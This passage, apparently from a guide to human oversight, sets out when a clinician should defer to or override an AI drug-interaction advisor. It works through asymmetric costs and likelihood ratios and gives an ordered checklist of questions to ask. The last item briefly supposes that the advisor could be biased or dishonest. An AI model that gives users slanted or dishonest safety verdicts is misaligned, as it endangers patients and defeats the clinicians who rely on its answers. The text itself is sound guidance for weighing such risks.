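The stakes also make some overrides much easier to justify than others. She loses 1 unit if she wrongly rejects a "safe" verdict, but could lose 50 if she wrongly rejects a "not safe" one. In the hospital's test, 41 of the 44 pairs that the advisor called unsafe really were. To bring the risk that such a pair is unsafe below 2%, she would need evidence about 670 times as likely if the pair is safe as if it is unsafe. Proof that the advisor had confused one of the drugs with another might justify setting its warning aside and starting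 again, but a feeling that it is too cautious would not.

### The order in which to ask

It makes sense to start with quick questions that could settle whether to defer. The hospital can answer some of the later questions once for each version of the advisor, so nobody has to work them out while a patient waits.

1. Is there an alternative that is about as good? If so, she can use it and needs no answer about this pair.
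2. Can she look the answer up? A good study or the manufacturer's prescribing information may settle it without any deference.
3. What exactly did the advisor say? If its answers to several wordings conflict, she has no clear "safe" to rely on.
4. Has anyone tested this version on questions like hers? Without such tests she has no figures for s and f, and should not defer.
5. How often does it call dangerous pairs safe? From this and the share of unsafe pairs, she can work out the risk with q at zero. If that is too high, proof of honesty wouldn't help, and she needs other evidence or the alternative drug.
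6. What does a colleague think who hasn't seen the advisor's answer?
7. Is the advisor biased or dishonest? The hospital can test for bias in advance. Honesty comes last because it is the hardest to establish, and she needs to consider it only if a plausible value of q would change her decision.
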